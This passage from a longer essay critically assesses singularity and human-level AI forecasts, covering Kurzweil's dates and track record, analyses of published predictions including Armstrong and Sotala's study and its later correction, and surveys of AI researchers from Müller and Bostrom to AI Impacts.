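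Kurzweil kept both dates but lowered the gain in intelligence he predicted. He used to say that by 2045 "we will multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with machines, but in June 2024 he told the *Observer* that people would expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045. Under his 2005 calculation, a threshold a thousand times lower should have brought the singularity forward by six to ten years. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, since the 2005 calculation compared a year's production of computers with the whole human race, and the later claim is about how far people will extend their own minds. Still, the forecast has become much weaker, and anyone who remembers only the date will miss the change.

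The sequel still charts the falling price of computing but, according to *Halfway to the Singularity*, avoids numerical predictions about it. Its argument now depends more on the merger of humans with computers. Kurzweil expects people to link the outer layer of the brain to computers in the cloud through an interface that has millions of channels, perhaps tens of millions. The first implant that the company Neuralink placed in a person, in 2024, had 1,024 electrodes. Closing that gap requires surgery, clinical trials and regulatory approval, which cheaper chips do not speed up.

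### His record

Kurzweil cites his past accuracy as a reason to trust the later dates. His reputation for accuracy is also a commercial asset. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* noted that his businesses depended on the credibility of his vision, including Singularity University, which he co-founded and which charged $15,000 for a nine-day course.

The best material for testing Kurzweil's predictions is his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which has separate lists for 2009, 2019 and later years. In 2010 he graded his predictions for 2009. He counted 147 and called 115 entirely correct and another 12 essentially correct, for a total of 127, or 86%. On a different count he gave himself 102 out of 108.

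Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, organised an independent check of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and published it as *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). He split the predictions into 172 statements and asked volunteers to mark each one as true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false. Nine volunteers made 531 assessments, each following a list in random order so that nobody could pick the easy ones. Kurzweil got two extra years, until 2011, for his predictions to come true, and lost nothing for predictions that looked trivial. But he got no benefit of the doubt for vague wording, since a prediction had to be clear enough in 1999 for somebody to profit from it.

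The nine volunteers marked 42% of the statements true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, marked 30% true and 57% false. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster "with very poor self-assessment".

Some of the gap between 86% and 42% comes from how people count predictions. One of the 172 statements was that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and another was that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, so a failed prediction also produced an easy success. Splitting predictions can also lower a forecaster's score. If three predictions depend on a fourth that fails, a strict scorer records four failures where Kurzweil might record one. Readers of the results also suspected that he calls a technology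 "common" once anybody can buy it, while most people would wait until they saw it around them.

Neither score measures how hard the predictions were. Nobody asked a group of ordinary engineers in 1999 to make forecasts for 2009, so the 42% has no baseline. Many of the predictions were bold enough that 42% looks respectable for forecasts made ten years ahead.

In a follow-up, *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), Armstrong's volunteers found Kurzweil's twenty-year predictions considerably less accurate than those for 2009, and judged more than half of them strongly wrong. *Halfway to the Singularity* gives the totals as 24% right and 67% wrong, out of 105. Kurzweil had predicted that life expectancy would pass 100 by 2019, when it was about 79 in the United States. He did better on software. Speech recognition and automatic translation came into everyday use much as he had described.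 Many of the predictions he missed for 2009 had also come true by 2020. This pattern suggests that Kurzweil often gets the direction right but the date too early, which makes a forecast that consists mostly of a date less credible.

### The milestone chart

Some critics have dismissed the whole forecast as a religion. Others have examined the evidence, particularly a chart called "Countdown to Singularity" in Kurzweil's 2005 book. Each point on the chart is a milestone, such as the first cells, the printing press or the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago the milestone happened and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall close to a straight line, from gaps of two billion years near the origin of life down to fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

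The biologist PZ Myers objected in 2009 that Kurzweil had picked the events arbitrarily. Someone free to include the wheel and leave out the sail, or to combine several inventions into one point, can make almost any list fall on a line. Kurzweil had already answered this in the book by plotting fifteen lists of key events from different sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. All of them showed the same acceleration. The physicist Theodore Modis then merged overlapping events into 28 milestones, and the trend remained. Two of the fifteen lists are Modis's own, so the lists are not all independent, but this is still a good answer to the charge that Kurzweil rigged the selection.

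It does not address an objection that Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, raised in 2006. He argued that a chart built this way always points to "now", whenever someone draws it. A historian in 1900 who listed events from 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years earlier would find gaps of 9,000, 900 and 90 years, which form a straight line heading for 1900. A historian who did the same in 2026 would get a line heading for 2026. This happens whenever people remember the recent past in more detail than the distant past, as the compilers of all fifteen lists presumably did.

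The axes make the problem worse. If an event happened 14 years ago and the next event on the list has also happened, the gap between them cannot be longer than 14 years, so the most recent points have to be low. The chart still contains some information, because a list of evenly spaced events would produce a flat line over most of its length, and biologists have other reasons to think that complex life changed faster than bacteria did. But readers cannot use the chart to distinguish real acceleration from fading memory, and it does not support any particular year.

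Kelly also pointed out that an exponential curve has no "knee", a place where it turns sharply upward. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that technology was just reaching this knee, but any year will look like the knee if the graph ends soon after it. For example, a graph of 2ˣ seems to take off at about 7 if it runs from 0 to 10, and at about 97 if it runs from 0 to 100.

### Where the curves might bend

Modis, whose milestones Kurzweil had used, became one of his critics. He argued that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential, and that real growth follows a logistic, or S-shaped, curve, in which growth depends on both the current size and the room left. Far below the ceiling, the two curves are nearly identical, so a century of data that fits an exponential cannot rule out a slowdown in the next decade. Modis fitted an S-curve to his own milestones and concluded that change was already about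 as fast as it would ever be. He said that if a process is logistic, it can grow only about another hundredfold after its apparent "knee", the point where growth seems to turn sharply upward.

Kurzweil accepts that each paradigm follows an S-curve, but he argues that a new paradigm begins as the old one flattens, so successive S-curves produce continuing exponential growth. Computing had changed paradigms four times by 2001. He expected chips to reach their limits by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to replace them.

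Neither man's forecast has held up well since then. Kurzweil's curve put $1,000 of computing at about 5 × 10¹⁰ calculations a second in 2005, and his later data put it near 10¹⁴ in 2023. That increase of about 2,000 times is well above Modis's hundredfold limit, if that limit applies to computing alone. But nanotubes have not replaced silicon, and parallel silicon processors fell short of Kurzweil's forecast by a factor of 100. Computing has already moved to a new technology four times, which is decent evidence that it could do so again, but not that it will do so on Kurzweil's schedule.

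Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made the best-known objection about software in 2011. They argued that a singularity by 2045 would require a detailed scientific understanding of human intelligence, and that such understanding does not grow exponentially. As researchers study a complex natural system more deeply, they find more special cases and need more elaborate theories. Allen and Greaves called this the "complexity brake". The neuroscientist David Linden similarly objected that Kurzweil confuses the collection of data about the brain, which may be growing exponentially, with insight, which grows only steadily.

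Kurzweil answered within days that Allen had overestimated how much there was to understand. He wrote that the human genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, and that roughly half of that describes the brain. He concluded that the brain's design must be much simpler than its trillions of connections suggest, with the same patterns repeated many times. Myers had already attacked a version of this argument in 2010. He pointed out that the brain develops through interactions between proteins, cells and the environment that the genome does not specify, so the genome is not a blueprint.

 

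The argument has since lost some of its force, because Kurzweil and Allen both assumed that engineers would have to understand the brain first. Developers of large language models mostly skipped that step. They trained general-purpose networks on more data with more computing power, and the networks acquired abilities that nobody had worked out how to program. This makes Kurzweil's date of 2029 more plausible, although it weakens his explanation for it. The complexity brake may still apply to the merger he predicts for 2045, since connecting millions of channels to a living brain usefully requires knowing a good deal about how it works.

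### Pinker and Hofstadter

The psychologist Steven Pinker was blunter, telling *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008 that there was not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity. He said that being able to imagine a future does not make it likely, and cited the jet packs and underwater cities that futurists had promised when he was a child. He also said that raw processing power does not magically solve problems.

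The comparison with jet packs is a fair warning about futurists in general, but it doesn't address Kurzweil's argument, which starts from measured trends. There was no century of data showing jet packs getting twice as good every year. The remark about processing power is a stronger objection, though Kurzweil had written in 2001 that hardware was "a necessary but not sufficient condition". Extra computing power has since done more than Pinker suggested, as long as researchers also had suitable algorithms and data.

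In 2007 Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, described the books of Kurzweil and Moravec as a mixture of good and crazy ideas, blended so thoroughly that a reader could hardly separate them. A year later he said that a singularity might happen someday, but he doubted it would come within the next couple of centuries because he thought life and intelligence were far more complex than its believers supposed.

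In a 2023 interview he said that large language models had shaken some of his most basic beliefs. He had expected machines to take a very long time to come near human thought, and now feared that they would soon far surpass people. He found the prospect frightening and depressing, so wishful thinking is unlikely to explain his change of mind. He changed it because of programs' ability to use language. That ability is relevant to the forecast for 2029, but it provides very little evidence about whether people will merge with machines by 2045.

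## Are the dates always twenty years away, and within the forecaster's lifetime?

Most objections to Kurzweil's dates concern his charts and assumptions. Two others apply to forecasters as a group, and critics often raise them without looking at anybody's reasoning. One is that forecasters always put the singularity about twenty years away. The other, known as the Maes–Garreau claim, is that people predict a hoped-for technology will arrive just within their own expected lifetime. Researchers can check both claims against published forecasts.

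### Just in time

The Maes–Garreau claim began with Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab. Some of her colleagues hoped to escape death through mind uploading, the hypothetical copying of a person's mind to a computer. In 1993 she gave a talk in Linz called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea", which her colleague, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, later described in his book *Flesh and Machines*. According to Brooks, Maes had found as many people as she could who had publicly predicted uploading, and each had predicted it for the year they would turn seventy.

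This would be striking evidence, but nobody can check it because Maes never wrote up the talk and did not keep the data. To make up for this, Kelly (2007), in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, collected every prediction of the singularity he could find, along with the forecasters' birth dates, with a researcher's help. In half the cases, the singularity would arrive before the forecaster died, assuming he lived to be 100. Kelly named the resulting "law" after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed people predicting that other exciting technologies would arrive within their own lifetimes.

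It is weak support that half of the forecasts fit, because Kelly assumes a lifespan of 100 years. Someone who makes a forecast at 40 can then pick any date up to sixty years ahead and still fit the pattern. The choice of lifespan also matters a good deal. Kurzweil turned 70 in 2018 and would be 97 in 2045, so his date for the singularity passes Kelly's test but fails Maes's.

Kelly's list had errors as well. It gave Bostrom's prediction as 2004, although Bostrom had spread his probability across the whole twenty-first century and beyond. The figure may come from the earliest date in Bostrom's hardware calculation. Yudkowsky's entry, 2005, was the low end of a range that ran to 2020, and he had since dropped the range in favour of a broader distribution. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky was listed under 2070, though he had also given an estimate of "5 to 500" years. Correcting the list would not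 always hurt Kelly's case, since all of Yudkowsky's range fell well within Yudkowsky's own expected lifetime. But the list can't show when people really expect the event if it reduces a century of uncertainty to one early year.

Critics soon treated the pattern as established. In 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine, attacked Kurzweil and like-minded people for predicting fabulous advances in "a period so conveniently short it offers themselves hope of life everlasting". *First Things*, a religious magazine, quoted the remark with approval. Kelly had offered a less insulting explanation, that people find it very hard to imagine the world after their own death and so place whatever they can imagine before it. A forecaster might then choose a date within his lifetime without hoping to be saved. Vinge would have been between 61 and 86 during the window he predicted, and he dreaded what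 the singularity might bring.

### Ninety-five predictions

The largest early test of both objections came from the Singularity Institute, which had good reason to want forecasts taken seriously. It paid two researchers, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, to search the literature for predictions about AI. They found 257 made since 1950, of which 95 gave some kind of date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong, who organised the check of Kurzweil's record, and Kaj Sotala, who worked at the institute, then analysed the predictions in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012).

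To compare the 95 statements, Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using rules he gave in *AI timeline prediction data*. He took the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median expert's answer if the source was a survey. If a forecaster dated only a lesser or greater kind of AI, he used that date unchanged. He had to interpret phrases such as "during this century" himself. The same simplification spoiled Kelly's list, but Armstrong published his rules and data and invited readers to produce their own estimates. He also included his own 2007 forecast of AI in 2207, which he no longer believed.

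The sample is small. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), AI Impacts knew of around 1,300 public predictions by 2018, a count that includes surveys as well as individual statements.

Armstrong and Sotala expected the forecasts to be poor before they looked at them. People become good at judgements that they make repeatedly and with quick feedback, but nobody has seen human-level AI arrive, so forecasters have had no such feedback. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished between problems that need "grind" and those that need "insight". A manager can often estimate how long a large but familiar project will take, but mathematicians rarely try to predict when somebody will prove the Riemann hypothesis. Hardware extrapolation treats AI as grind, which works only if no new insights are needed, and most of the people who used it had not shown that.

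The 95 dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between forecasts were common. Seven of them fell after 2100. Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 of the forecasts as expert and 33 as non-expert. Of these, 21 expert forecasts (34%) and 13 non-expert forecasts (39%) named a date 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 forecasts that had already failed followed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else and that new forecasts probably contained the same errors as the old ones.

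The saying about twenty years was partly true. *AI timeline predictions*, a 2012 post about the same data, found that the forecasts fit a range of 15 to 25 years better than the usual stereotype of 20 to 30. Still, almost two thirds of the forecasts fell outside the range of 15 to 25 years.

The evidence for the Maes–Garreau claim was weaker. Of the 55 predictions for which the forecaster's life expectancy could be estimated, only 12, or 22%, fell within five years of the expected death, before or after. If the dates had been spread evenly from thirty years before the expected death to thirty years after it, about nine would have fallen within that range by chance.

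AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* also tests the claim, using a cleaned version of the data. If everyone expected AI at the end of their own life, a 30-year-old might predict it in fifty years and a 60-year-old in twenty, so age and the number of years predicted would have a strong negative correlation. The actual correlation was −0.017, practically zero.

Neither test rules out the looser version of the claim in Kelly's law, in which the date may fall at any time before the forecaster's death. But a forecaster of 40 who names a date twenty years ahead fits this version whatever his motive, so fitting it is little evidence of wishful thinking. Also, Maes noticed the pattern in predictions about uploading, while the later researchers tested predictions about human-level AI. As AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* points out, uploading might save a person from death, but human-level AI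 by itself would not. The pattern could therefore still hold for uploading or for the singularity, but nobody has collected good data on either, so a critic who asserts that it does is guessing.

### The misread column

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts found that one of the study's main results came from a spreadsheet error. The published data did not divide people into experts and non-experts. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column about how each forecaster reached a date. One label in that column, "expert authority", covered both experts who gave no reason beyond their own judgement and non-experts who relied on what experts thought. There were 62 predictions with that label, the same number as the supposed experts.

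An AI researcher who gave an argument for his date had therefore ended up among the non-experts. Kurzweil, Moravec, Good, Brooks and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber each appeared in both groups. Such repeats made up only a little over a tenth of the data, but the comparison no longer meant what the authors had thought, and both of them accepted the correction. AI Impacts had already sorted the forecasters into four groups by their field of work, and Armstrong sent Grace new figures for those groups:

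| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different, though the last of the four has fewer than ten people. The cluster around twenty years also looks weaker. In the original study, 36% of all forecasts fell within a ten-year window, while here the same share is spread over about fifteen years. Most of the clustering comes from AGI researchers and futurists, the people with the greatest personal interest in the subject.

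AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* suggests this happens because people who think human-level AI is feasible soon are more likely to make a career of building it, so the field fills up with optimists before anyone learns anything there. In forecasts made since 2000, the median date was 2033 among AGI researchers and 2051 among other AI researchers. Selection could explain the 18-year gap, but so could AGI researchers understanding the problem better. The data can't separate the two explanations.

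Publication also biases predictions toward earlier dates, because someone who expects AI in fifteen years is more likely to write a book about it than someone who expects it in 150. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten authors who write about the year 2050, each expecting AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it and be counted, while the others will leave it out. An earlier version of the dataset recorded Kurzweil's side of his bet with Mitch Kapor as a prediction but left out Kapor's. AI Impacts estimated the total effect of such biases at less than a decade, based on the gap between public statements and survey answers.

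AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains a subtler flaw in Armstrong and Sotala's comparison with failed forecasts. Suppose that in each of the years 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AI in ten years, another in twenty and another in thirty. By 2011, six of the nine predictions have failed: three ten-year predictions, two twenty-year and one thirty-year. Ten-year predictions make up half of the failures but only a third of the total, although forecasters' habits haven't changed. Failed predictions should therefore tend to have shorter timelines than the rest. If the timelines look the same, as they did in the study, the newer predictions probably differ from the older ones.

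In the cleaned set of 65 predictions, people writing before and after 2000 predicted similar numbers of years. The six forecasts from before 1980 were all shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. But when the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 63 of his colleagues in the early 1970s, their median answer was fifty years. They apparently had no option between twenty and fifty, so the figure is rough, but it suggests that the famous early optimists were not typical of their field.

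Three of the original findings have held up: the forecasts vary enormously, a moderate share of them fall ten to 25 years ahead, and they do not cluster around the forecaster's death. The claims that experts forecast just like everybody else, and that new forecasts will fail because old ones did, have not held up. Armstrong's conclusion that people should be much less certain about any date did not depend on the misread column. In 2012 he gave an 80% range of "something like five to 100 years".

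### When a constant distance is a bad sign

Suppose a forecaster in 1990 projects the growth of computing power and predicts human-level AI by 2010. When 2010 passes without it, she uses the same method to predict 2030. Her method had a fair test and failed. Unless she can explain what went wrong and change her calculation, readers have no reason to trust the new date. Moravec's early revisions come close to this, although he did explain them by citing a shortage of money.

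Suppose she dies in 2009, and in 2026 a man who has studied language models predicts that AI will arrive in 2046. Both said "twenty years", but the failure of her hardware calculation is evidence against his argument only if he used her method. It is still a reason for caution about all such forecasts, since confident people have been wrong before. AI Impacts adds that if forecasters in different decades keep naming the same distance while everything they could have based it on has changed, their forecasts may have little basis.

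Selective publication could produce the same pattern without any mistake by the forecasters. If people's honest estimates range from five to five hundred years in every decade, and publishers and readers care mainly about those between ten and thirty, the published forecasts will always cluster around twenty years. Different people will make these forecasts over time, and no one has to postpone a predicted date for the pattern to appear.

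One person can even reasonably keep saying "twenty years" if she believes that AI could arrive through an unpredictable discovery, with a steady chance of about 3.4% each year. Her median would stay at twenty years for as long as AI failed to arrive. Similarly, a radioactive atom with a half-life of twenty years has an even chance of decaying in the next twenty, and if it has not decayed after ten, the chance for the following twenty is still even. But her forecast can still be tested. She gave only one chance in eight to sixty years passing without AI, so if that happens, she should start to wonder whether 3.4% was too high.

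Kurzweil has not postponed his predictions. *Machines of Loving Grace* describes him as repeating the same dates over the years. In 2005, his dates of 2029 and 2045 were 24 and 40 years away, and in late 2026 they are about three and nineteen years away. A reader who first sees the 2045 date now might well conclude that the singularity is always twenty years away.

### Quiggin and fusion power

The Australian economist John Quiggin recently expressed that conclusion in *The Singularity has been postponed*, subtitled "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away" and published on 19 October 2026. The piece republishes his 2005 review of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* under a new title. While reading a debate about AI and economic growth, Quiggin realised that he had already sketched the relevant analysis. He used AI, "in its role as improved Google", to find the review, and was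 surprised that it dated from 2005.

Quiggin's 2005 text, *Singularity draft review*, doesn't mention fusion. He observed that computing and communications were advancing rapidly while progress in other technology had become very slow. His copy of Kurzweil's book had taken six weeks to arrive from America, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for a steamship. A reader blamed the delay on publishing contracts, since a local publisher or a legal download could have delivered the book much sooner. Quiggin found Kurzweil unconvincing on biotechnology and nanotechnology, and thought only the argument from Moore's law deserved serious attention.

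He then asked what ever cheaper computing would do to the economy. The answer depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. If it is above one, people spend more on computing in total as it gets cheaper, and if it is below one, they spend less. For a constant elasticity *e*, total spending is proportional to the price raised to the power 1 − *e*. Take a thousandfold fall in price, which is what twenty years of doubling every two years would bring:

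| Elasticity | Total spending on computing |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | Falls to a quarter |
| 1 | Stays the same |
| 1.2 | Rises fourfold |

In the first case, computers do much the same jobs for almost nothing, and the rest of the economy carries on as before. In the last, digital technology takes over one sector after another and growth speeds up. Quiggin pointed out that the rate of technical progress in digital communications had jumped from 4 or 5% a year to about 70% around 1990, and that a few years of such growth across the economy would make most economic calculations irrelevant. Steady growth of around 3% required an elasticity very close to one, which he called a knife-edge. He judged the real figure to be a little above one. He was unconvinced that the singularity was near but would not rule out the economic transformation, and he thought even a small probability of it was worth planning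 for.

Quiggin's argument has aged well. When he reposted the review in 2012, in *Singularity review repost*, he saw no need to change much. He posted it again on 29 November 2026, in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, and set out two possibilities for the current boom. Superintelligent agents might take over the economy, or AI might transform fields such as coding and mathematics but leave others largely unchanged, in which case investors would lose most of the money they had put into data centres. He found the second a bit more plausible but added that "no one can tell for sure", which is much less confident than saying superhuman AI is like fusion.

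The comparison with fusion fits the facts poorly. The old joke is that fusion's date gets a year later every year, whereas many forecasters have moved their dates for superhuman AI earlier. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews forecasts by several groups and finds that they have moved sharply earlier, and the medians in surveys of AI researchers have also moved earlier. Hofstadter changed his mind in the same direction.

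Dates sometimes slip. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed* records that one forecaster at the AI Futures Project moved his median from 2031 to 2035 between April 2025 and January 2026, which is faster than the predicted dates for fusion power ever receded. There is a better record to check for narrower achievements, such as winning at poker. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the dates that surveyed experts gave for a series of milestones with what happened, and counts six that were too early and six that were too late.

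The new, earlier dates may still be wrong. Forecasters can follow a fashion towards optimism as easily as towards caution, and 80,000 Hours says that the heads of AI companies have been too optimistic, though they have also been among the most accurate about recent progress. But the dates have not been receding, so a critic who thinks the new ones are too early needs an argument about AI itself.

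## What AI researchers say when surveyed

Most of the dates in the previous section came from people who chose to publish one. Surveys also reach researchers who would never have written about human-level AI, so they are a better guide to what the field expects. But researchers can still ignore a survey, and their answers depend heavily on how the question is worded.

Most of the main surveys ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and none ask when the singularity will come. HLMI means roughly that machines can do people's work at least as well as people can. The exact definition varies between surveys, and some versions are much harder to satisfy than others.

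### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a short questionnaire about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to about 550 people. They asked for the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, assuming that science continued without major disruption. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defines HLMI as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Müller and Bostrom avoided the terms "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence" because people associated them with particular groups and opinions.

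The overall medians were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. Respondents also estimated how soon machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions once HLMI existed. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. The groups differed as follows:

| Group | Replies | 50% chance of HLMI | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI |
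|---|---|---|---|
| Two AGI conferences, 2012 | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% |
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 2011 | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 55% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 75% |

People at the AGI conferences, who believed that the field should return to building general intelligence, supplied 42% of the replies and pulled the overall figures towards their own. But the date they gave for HLMI in 2013 was only eight to ten years earlier than the other groups' dates. The groups differed much more over superintelligence. The paper's abstract reports that experts expect superintelligence less than thirty years after HLMI, but the most cited authors gave that an even chance.

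Respondents also disagreed about which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI. In the AGI group, 46% chose whole brain emulation, the detailed copying of a brain in software, but none of the most cited authors did. Mind uploading would also work by this kind of copying.

The AGI group gave more weight than the most cited authors did to both extremely good outcomes and catastrophic ones. On average, its members gave a 24% chance that HLMI would end in an existential catastrophe, against 8% for the most cited authors and 6% for the Greek association. That estimate makes it less likely that their early dates came from wishful thinking.

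The 90% date of 2075 is probably too early as a summary, because 28 respondents said that the chance of HLMI would never reach 90%, and Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of their averages. Some sceptics also refused to answer. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI research since the 1960s, wrote back that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". To find out whether others had stayed away for similar reasons, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied, and three of them answered. Two of the three were from the group of most cited authors and gave earlier dates than that group's median, but three people are too few to conclude much from.

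A different group answered a related question in 2006, at a Dartmouth College conference marking the fiftieth anniversary of AI research. The organisers asked when machines would, at the earliest, be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 41% said in more than fifty years and another 41% said never. This milestone is harder than Müller and Bostrom's, since a machine could do most jobs without simulating every aspect of a mind, but the Dartmouth group's greater scepticism is still striking.

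### The AI Impacts surveys

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, rather than relying on people who attend meetings about AGI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey, which went to 1,634 researchers who had published at two machine learning conferences in 2015. Of these, 352 (21%) replied. The invitation did not mention the subject, so that people with strong views about it would be no more likely than others to reply.

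They also made the definition stricter. HLMI now meant that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A machine that matched a typical person in most professions would meet Müller and Bostrom's definition but fall well short of this one.

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and her colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. If three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2050 at 90%, 50% and 10%, the average is 50%, so the group's date is 2050. This method is slightly different from taking the middle person's date, although people usually call both results a median. These curves eventually reach 100%, so they can't represent someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that HLMI will never exist.

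In the 2016 survey, the average forecast was a 10% chance of HLMI within nine years and a 50% chance within 45 years, or by 2061. Respondents with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, and those with first degrees from North America expected it in 74. That 44-year gap is far larger than any between Müller and Bostrom's groups. Seniority and citation count made no clear difference.

The word "every" probably explains much of the delay. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 about different shares of human tasks, and 164 of the 406 they approached completed the survey. The median respondent gave AI systems an even chance of being able to do 90% of the tasks people are paid for within 25 years, and 99% within 50 years. People who attended the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates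 than the others and were more certain of them, much as Müller and Bostrom's AGI group had been.

A 2019 survey raises doubts about how closely respondents read the definitions they are given. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that 524 of 2,652 conference authors replied (20%), of whom 296 gave usable forecasts. They were asked when machines would be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This should happen well before machines beat people at everything, which was the question in the 2016 survey. Yet the 2019 forecast was 2060, and the 2016 answers give 2058 when calculated the same way. Either researchers had become more pessimistic in three years or the easier definition made little difference to their answers. There is some evidence of pessimism. When 49 people from the 2016 survey answered the original question again, their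 forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, but a change of that size in so small a group could easily be chance.

AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024. The last column gives the answers to a second question, about occupations instead of tasks.

| Year of survey | Respondents | 50% chance that machines beat people at every task | 50% chance that machines can take over every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
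| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The predicted date for tasks barely moved in the first six years, then jumped by thirteen years in a single year. The obvious explanation is that OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues had also expanded the survey from two publication venues to six, but researchers from the new venues held much the same opinions as the rest (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025).

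Forecasts for specific achievements changed much less. Respondents in both years estimated dates for the same 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, and on average the dates moved only one year earlier. Respondents expected most of these tasks within about ten years, so the dates had less room to move. Still, since the forecast for machines surpassing humans moved thirteen years earlier and these forecasts only one, researchers may be reporting a change of mood as much as a new calculation.

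AI Impacts sent out the fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people and 2,052 replied, a response rate of 10%, about half that of 2016. AI Impacts then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents. Their date for HLMI was 2042.

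Between 2016 and 2024, the predicted wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell from 45 years to 18. Had the wait stayed at 45 years, the 2024 respondents would have predicted HLMI in 2069 rather than 2042. Their answers were 21 months old when published and may have been out of date by then, because forecasts in this field have been changing quickly.

The sample may now be missing some of the best-informed people. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences from which it takes its names. If company researchers expect HLMI sooner than academics do, a representative sample would give a date earlier than 2042. Other biases are harder to judge. In 2016 the people who replied had fewer citations than those who didn't and had spent less time in the field. Neither characteristic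 predicted the dates people gave, so the effect was probably small. But the 2016 result is weak evidence about the current survey, which nine out of ten people didn't answer.

### Tasks or occupations

The two columns of dates in the table are hard to reconcile. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would beat people at every task by 2047, but they didn't give the same chance of every occupation being automatable until 2116, 69 years later.

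For the second question, an occupation counts as fully automatable when machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers. An occupation is presumably made up of tasks. A surgeon, for example, examines scans, makes incisions, talks to patients and decides when not to operate. So once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, every occupation should be automatable at about the same time.

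One explanation is that full automation takes longer because businesses have to adopt the machines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted mostly by language models under human supervision, describes the second question as being about economic deployment as well as capability. But both questions included instructions to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore work in which being human matters in itself, such as jury service, so this explanation works only if many respondents disregarded the instructions.

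Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they mention some differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to estimate when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about such a job first probably leads people to give a later date than they would after only reading the phrase "every task".

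If the two questions describe the same event, the 69-year gap is a framing effect, caused by the wording. The gap is longer than almost any transhumanist expects the singularity to take from 2023. The 2016 answers were even stranger. Respondents from Asia expected machines to outdo people at every task in 30 years, but expected the job of an AI researcher to take 109 years to automate. North Americans gave figures of 74 and 124 years. Taken literally, these answers mean that machines would be better and cheaper at everything for at least 50 years before they could replace AI researchers.

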